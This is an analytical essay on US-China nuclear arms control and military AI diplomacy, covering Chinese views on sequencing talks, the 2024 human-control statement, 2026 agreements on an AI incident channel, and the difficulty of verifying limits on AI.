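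Wu argues that Chinese experts still worry about American missile defences and weapons designed to destroy missiles on the ground, so China may not have become more cooperative as its stockpile rose from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. A larger arsenal may not reassure them if American defences also improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a first strike destroyed nine in ten Chinese warheads and defences stopped half of the rest. China could land 13 warheads with its 2015 arsenal and 30 with its 2025 arsenal. But if defences improved enough to stop four in five, China could land only 12 with the larger arsenal.

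The worry persisted in July 2025. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) describes a Track II meeting in Shanghai that month, where Chinese participants said that their country's existing arsenal was now thought too small even for minimum deterrence. Many were also concerned about Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system. This reasoning creates a difficulty for Washington, because a government that follows it can never say how many warheads would be enough.

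Secrecy explains why China would refuse to disclose its missile sites, since the list would help an attacker, but it doesn't explain China's silence about a hotline, which would reveal no sites. China also doesn't object to launch notices in principle. It has exchanged them with Russia under an agreement signed in 2009, and in September 2024, two months after suspending the nuclear talks, it told Washington in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific. The top-down account fits better, because China has a standing arrangement with Russia, a partner, but gave the United States, a rival, only a one-time notice.

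American critics see a simpler motive. Gallagher quotes Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's head of policy, as calling the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" of the kind that Washington and Moscow had developed, and Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute as accusing China of "free-riding at the world's expense". Critics can also point to later events. When foreign researchers found new missile silos in China's deserts in 2021, Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills. The Toda Peace Institute observes that China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 avoided commitments on transparency and on limits to its growing forces. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, a pace that would add about 80 warheads for each year spent waiting for trust.

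Zhao's research supports part of this criticism. He doubts that American weapons are the main cause of the buildup, since China did not expand its forces much after Reagan announced his missile-defence programme in 1983 or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Silos are also not the cheapest way to counter missile defence. He gives more weight to Chinese leaders' political goals. They believe that a stronger nuclear force will make Washington treat China as a peer and stop challenging its core interests. They made their clearest decision to speed up the buildup in early 2021, after the first Trump administration had attacked China's political system during the pandemic.

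If Zhao is right, China's demand for a stable relationship and its nuclear buildup are parts of the same policy. Beijing can sincerely want political acceptance before it discusses weapons, and also believe that building more weapons is the way to get it. It would then see little reason to hurry into talks, whatever Washington did. In May 2026, for example, Trump was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth up to $14 billion and calling it "a very good negotiating chip". A Chinese official could take the delay as the sort of respect that makes talks possible, or as proof that the buildup was winning concessions. Approving the package would have looked like new hostility, and therefore like another reason to build more weapons.

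The disagreement over the order of steps looks real. Zhao described it before most of the buildup, and it fits both the timing of Chinese refusals and the arrangement with Russia. But it does not show that China would accept limits if Washington met its political demands. Beijing has gained by waiting and might come to prefer delay, even if it is sincere about the order.

Chinese writers, in turn, doubt American willingness. *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), a Chinese perspective in the July issue of the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Today*, accuses Washington of criticising China for avoiding dialogue while never taking its concerns seriously. "Never" is probably too strong, but the Americans did leave the no-first-use proposal unanswered, as the Chinese did with the hotline. Gallagher found that China had moved forward on arms control when its leaders thought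 other nuclear powers were coming to accept their ideas about security, and that those leaders had been repeatedly disappointed.

### Principles of behaviour and small steps

Zhao thinks Washington should accept part of China's preferred sequence. In 2024 he recommended that the two governments build confidence through top-down discussions of principles of behaviour, drawing on what worked in the Cold War. He thinks nuclear policy is now so entangled with the political rivalry that negotiators will struggle to separate them. He also asked Beijing to work out how it wants to be reassured, because Washington can do little with a general demand for respect.

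In his Foreign Affairs article, Zhao suggests starting with the principle of preventing the first use of nuclear weapons. A simple mutual pledge would not persuade the Americans, so he wants each side to explain which changes in the other's forces and deployments would make such a commitment believable. If those discussions went well, Washington could tie its decisions about short-range nuclear weapons in Asia to limits on comparable Chinese ones. The talks would open with a principle, as Chinese officials prefer, and soon move to questions about particular missiles.

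In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, published two months before the Shenzhen summit, Zhao (2026) sees "little foreseeable prospect" of arms-control agreements. Each government regards its own strategy as a response to the other's, and he hopes both will at least examine how their policies look from outside. The argument over "fairness and reciprocity" shows how quickly an agreed phrase can become a new grievance, which is a good reason to ask early what a principle would mean for actual weapons.

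Gallagher proposes that the two countries look for small steps that each already considers useful by its own strategic logic, and take on more ambitious ones if both keep their word. They could then avoid arguing about principles, because neither would have to change how the other thinks about security. Biden and Xi took a step like this in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Americans could regard that as a specific safeguard, and the Chinese could regard it as a declaration of responsible intent.

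Notice of missile launches might work in the same way. It would reduce the chance that Washington mistakes a test for an attack, and it might appeal to Beijing as recognition of its status. Klingensmith (2026), who spent twenty years as an American military officer in the nuclear field, argues in *Rethinking Strategic Stability with China* that China resists arms control partly because other states do not grant it the rank it believes it has earned. Washington has exchanged launch notices with Moscow since the Cold War, so offering Beijing an agreement on the same terms would recognise it as an equal without giving up any weapons. Critics could fairly object that this rewards the buildup, but it would require little of Washington, and the notices would be useful even if China's intentions were bad.

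Wu wants a larger concession, in which Washington would acknowledge that it is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation and show restraint in building the weapons and defences that might change this. An acknowledgement alone would be easy to make and easy for a later president to withdraw, so it might not satisfy Chinese planners, who have to think about US defences in the 2040s. It would still be a modest test of Wu's explanation. If China's fear for its arsenal is the main obstacle, the acknowledgement should make Chinese officials at least somewhat more willing to discuss launch notices and hotlines.

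The Shenzhen dialogue gives both governments a chance to try these ideas. Approval from their leaders may not be enough. In November 2023, days after the American proposals, Biden and Xi told their officials to hold further talks on arms control, but China still declined a second meeting. In 2026, though, the American and Chinese presidents have met three times and agreed on a description of the whole relationship, which is closer to what Chinese officials had asked for. If those officials now agree to exchange launch notices, the state of the relationship was probably a large part of the problem. If they ask for another declaration first, Colby and other critics will have a stronger case. But if Washington has approved the arms package for Taiwan by then, the refusal would match what Zhao predicted in 2011 and would be much weaker evidence of whether China wants an agreement.

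## China and the United States on military AI

China sent officials to Geneva in May 2024 to discuss artificial intelligence with the United States, while it was putting off a second meeting on nuclear weapons. Armed forces can use AI to analyse intelligence, recommend targets, steer drones and advise commanders, and both countries badly want to lead in it. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of technology. But both governments fear that a faulty system could start a war or make one worse. In a 2021 position paper, China listed miscalculation and damage to "strategic mutual trust" among the dangers of military AI.

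### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their summit in California in November 2023, and the delegations met on 14 May. Two technology officials led the Americans: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Chinese delegation included officials from several technical ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, worked on relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

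The Americans wanted to compare how the two governments handled the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about misuse of the technology, including by China. They had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology export restrictions. The Chinese delegates also discussed risks and said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, but they protested strongly against the American restrictions.

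Both governments publicly called the meeting constructive. In private, American officials were reportedly frustrated that Chinese officials kept returning to export controls. A complaint about computer chips sounds like a change of subject to someone who came to discuss how to test an AI model. But the Chinese could fairly ask why a government trying to slow their AI industry should learn how that industry manages its risks. The two governments did not hold another official meeting on AI for more than two years.

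Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued such talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for persuading a sceptical Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them the same reason for caution that Khrushchev had when he compared inspectors to a mouse near cheese.

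### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China agreed to this despite bad relations, having suspended the nuclear talks four months earlier. That May, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to match American, British and French commitments that only humans would make such decisions.

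The two presidents did not define human control or arrange a way to verify it. They also ruled out something that neither government was known to want. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, though they have not formally committed to renouncing one. The centre expects the risks to depend more on how military organisations use AI than on any single model's capabilities.

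Suppose an officer in Arden has six minutes to decide whether Borland has launched an attack. An AI system that has been right in every drill estimates a 97 per cent chance that it has, and the officer recommends retaliation. The president agrees. Humans have made the decision, as Arden promised, but they have relied almost entirely on a machine. An inspector from Borland who visited the command centre would see officers, telephones and locked switches, but would learn little about how often anyone overrules the system.

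The statement was still useful as a precedent. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that it showed the two countries could agree on matters of existential importance despite their security concerns. Officials could also build on its wording by asking, for example, whether human control requires a second source of warning that does not depend on AI.

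### The agreements of 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". Americans usually ask for transparency first.

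China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This setting may have suited Beijing because export controls, which the Americans had tried to keep out of the Geneva meeting, are a normal subject in trade talks.

Trump seemed to want little from the summit on AI. On 24 September he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). By the end of the visit the two governments had agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which differ slightly.

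| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "Super Intelligence." The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese account kept the ordinary term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The difference in wording may never matter, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting a fault in an ordinary targeting program could claim that the channel did not cover it.

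ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. If a drone fired by mistake near Taiwan, a line between commanders might be more useful than one between AI officials.

### Whether the November exchange took place

In October both sides were trying to make AI cooperation an outcome of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said that meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

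Two days later, an editorial in China Daily (2026) welcomed dialogue but accused Washington of urging cooperation while restricting exports. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The same day, China News Service (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's response to an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said nobody should form closed and exclusive groups in AI.

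The presidents still met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Trump told an interviewer they had agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but added, "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also said he would not allow strong regulation that sought to "control and suppress" the technology.

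None of this clearly amounts to the promised exchange. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that officials had held, postponed or cancelled it. Officials may have met privately, or Washington may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If the talks were delayed, the new chip restrictions would be an obvious possible explanation, but nobody has shown that they caused the delay.

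The channel is unfinished too. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two governments have therefore agreed on a concrete step in general terms but have not yet shown that they have taken it.

### What to do first

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a November 2025 commentary, Xiao calls rebuilding basic mutual trust between China and the United States "the only viable path forward". She wants the two governments to do this through concrete measures and incremental adjustments, which is close to the steps-first view. But she first suggests that each country reconsider how it sees the other, so that competition over AI no longer looks like a fight for survival. The two would then identify the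 areas too sensitive for cooperation, stop expanding them, and work together on less sensitive matters such as safety practices.

In her second article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recommends steps that require less trust at the start. The two governments would begin by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and, if these worked, could turn them into a permanent system for crises. She thinks the most promising subject for early cooperation is misuse by terrorists, criminals and other groups outside government. For example, the two countries could list kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection, or AI-assisted cyberattacks that each promises not to carry out. She thinks AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be less politically sensitive, and so the easiest subject on which to show goodwill.

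Xiao sets a modest political condition for official talks. She thinks they need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that governments could help by not imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The American chip restrictions of 16 November were what she had warned against, yet Xi still met Trump three days later. This suggests that her condition makes talks easier but is not strictly necessary, at least for presidents. She also criticises her own government, saying that it has not published a clear agenda and has let Americans shape much of the discussion.

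Yuyuan Tantian's *What China and the US Will Discuss on AI in November*, a Chinese state-media commentary from October 2026, goes into more detail about the rules. It suggests that officials first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a government that fails to report one. Wider international discussions would follow. The commentary presents incident reports as a way for governments to learn how the risks are changing, which they cannot see without collecting cases.

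American proposals also favour regular contact on a narrow subject. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need "a habit of talking". Lonergan takes the confidence-building measures of the Cold War as a guide. Neither approach requires the two countries to settle what kind of relationship they want. Yuyuan Tantian asks for more than most of the Americans do, because a rule with consequences for breaking it is stricter than a voluntary channel.

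Perry World House would start with the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. It doubts that the three largest nuclear powers can adapt Cold War treaties to their situation, or that they will settle the disputes that could lead to war. But governments are worried about military AI and have made modest progress on it, and Perry World House thinks that interest could help reduce nuclear risks. The human-control statement supports this, since Biden and Xi agreed to it while their nuclear talks were suspended. The danger is that China begins to treat AI proposals as nuclear ones. If Washington asked how AI fits into China's early-warning system, Beijing might well see the question as another request for its nuclear secrets.

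Americans have often put principles first as well. In February 2023 the State Department published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other governments to endorse it. More than fifty did, but China was not among them. In 2024 Washington pressed for a declaration on human control, and in Shenzhen Trump welcomed guardrails without saying what they were. Melanie Sisson, an American researcher to whom Xiao was replying in 2025, wanted the two countries to start by ranking the kinds of AI-powered military crisis they most needed to govern.

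### Why inspectors would struggle

The two governments are talking about contact points and declarations partly because inspection, the usual remedy for distrust, works badly on AI. If Arden scraps 50 missiles, Borland's inspectors can count the pieces, but if they watch Arden delete a targeting program, Arden may still have a copy on another drive. Arden can copy the file in minutes, and satellites can't detect it.

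Inspectors could test a program instead, but a test shows only how the program behaved on that occasion. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake in one situation out of 10,000. Inspectors who tried 1,000 situations would find nothing wrong about 90 per cent of the time. Arden could also install a new version the day after they left. A limit on a missile's range may make sense for decades, but engineers can update a program that assists a pilot so that it replaces the pilot.

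Perry World House thinks people exaggerate this difficulty. A laboratory may release a better model every few months, but an army needs years to train people to use it and to change its routines. An agreement about how armies use AI could therefore outlast any particular model. Perry World House adds that much military AI has commercial origins, so some of the testing standards are already public and negotiators could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. These are good reasons to think governments could write a sensible agreement, but they help much less with detecting violations.

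Civilian and military uses also overlap. Software that recognises lorries in traffic can recognise them in a convoy. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and it has spread widely through both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then need access to many sites, and at each one they may learn things unrelated to the agreement. This makes the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe especially severe. To confirm that Arden's targeting program stays within a limit, Borland's experts would have to study it closely, and they might discover how to make it misclassify a tank as a bus.

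The advanced chips that train and run the largest models are easier to count because they fill big buildings that use a lot of electricity. But counting chips does not show what they are doing, and many military programs need only a few. The two governments are also quarrelling over chips. If China declared how many it had and where they were, American officials could more easily enforce the export controls that China objected to in Geneva.

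### Steps that need no inspectors

Both governments could still take steps that the other can observe from outside, or that are useful even if the other cannot check them. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each step would prove.

| First step | What the other side can see | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Name contact points and hold test calls | Whether somebody competent answers | That the office works, but almost nothing about intentions |
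| Explain how humans authorise a nuclear launch | A briefing, not the real system | Very little, because a false briefing is easy to give |
| Share methods for testing AI models | Whether the methods work on its own models | Some willingness to help, but nothing about secret military programs |
| Promise not to use AI to attack listed targets, such as hospitals | An attack, if it can trace one | Little at first, and more after a crisis in which no attack comes |
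| Hold back new technology restrictions before talks | Whether any appear | Something, if the government gives up pressure it wanted to use |

A hostile government could easily imitate the first four, so they are weak signals by the standard of Kydd's model. Contact points may still be the most useful of them, because they could prevent a mistake even while the two governments distrust each other.

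How useful alerts are depends on what each government knows about its own country's AI. Suppose an AI program from Arden shuts down a power station in Borland, and Borland's analysts see a 30 per cent chance that Arden did it on purpose. They think Arden would send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents and a false one after 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. The chance that the shutdown was deliberate then falls to about 18 per cent if an alert arrives and rises to about 56 per cent if none does.

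But the program may belong to a company that is slow to tell Arden's government. If Arden could send an alert after only 40 per cent of accidents, Borland would be as likely to receive one after an accident as after an attack. The chance would stay at 30 per cent whether or not an alert arrived, so Borland would learn nothing from the channel. Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities know most about advanced AI while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Before the two governments agree on anything further, each can narrow this gap by requiring prompt reports from its own companies.

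That kind of law would also be visible abroad, as would a pause in trade restrictions. Washington could announce that it would add no chip restrictions in the three months before a meeting, and Beijing could do the same for its controls on rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers buy from China. Both pauses could start on the same day, and each government could see at once whether the other kept its word. Each would give up more by pausing than by making another declaration on human control, so a pause would be somewhat better evidence that both want the talks to succeed. But neither would learn from it what the other's armed forces are building.
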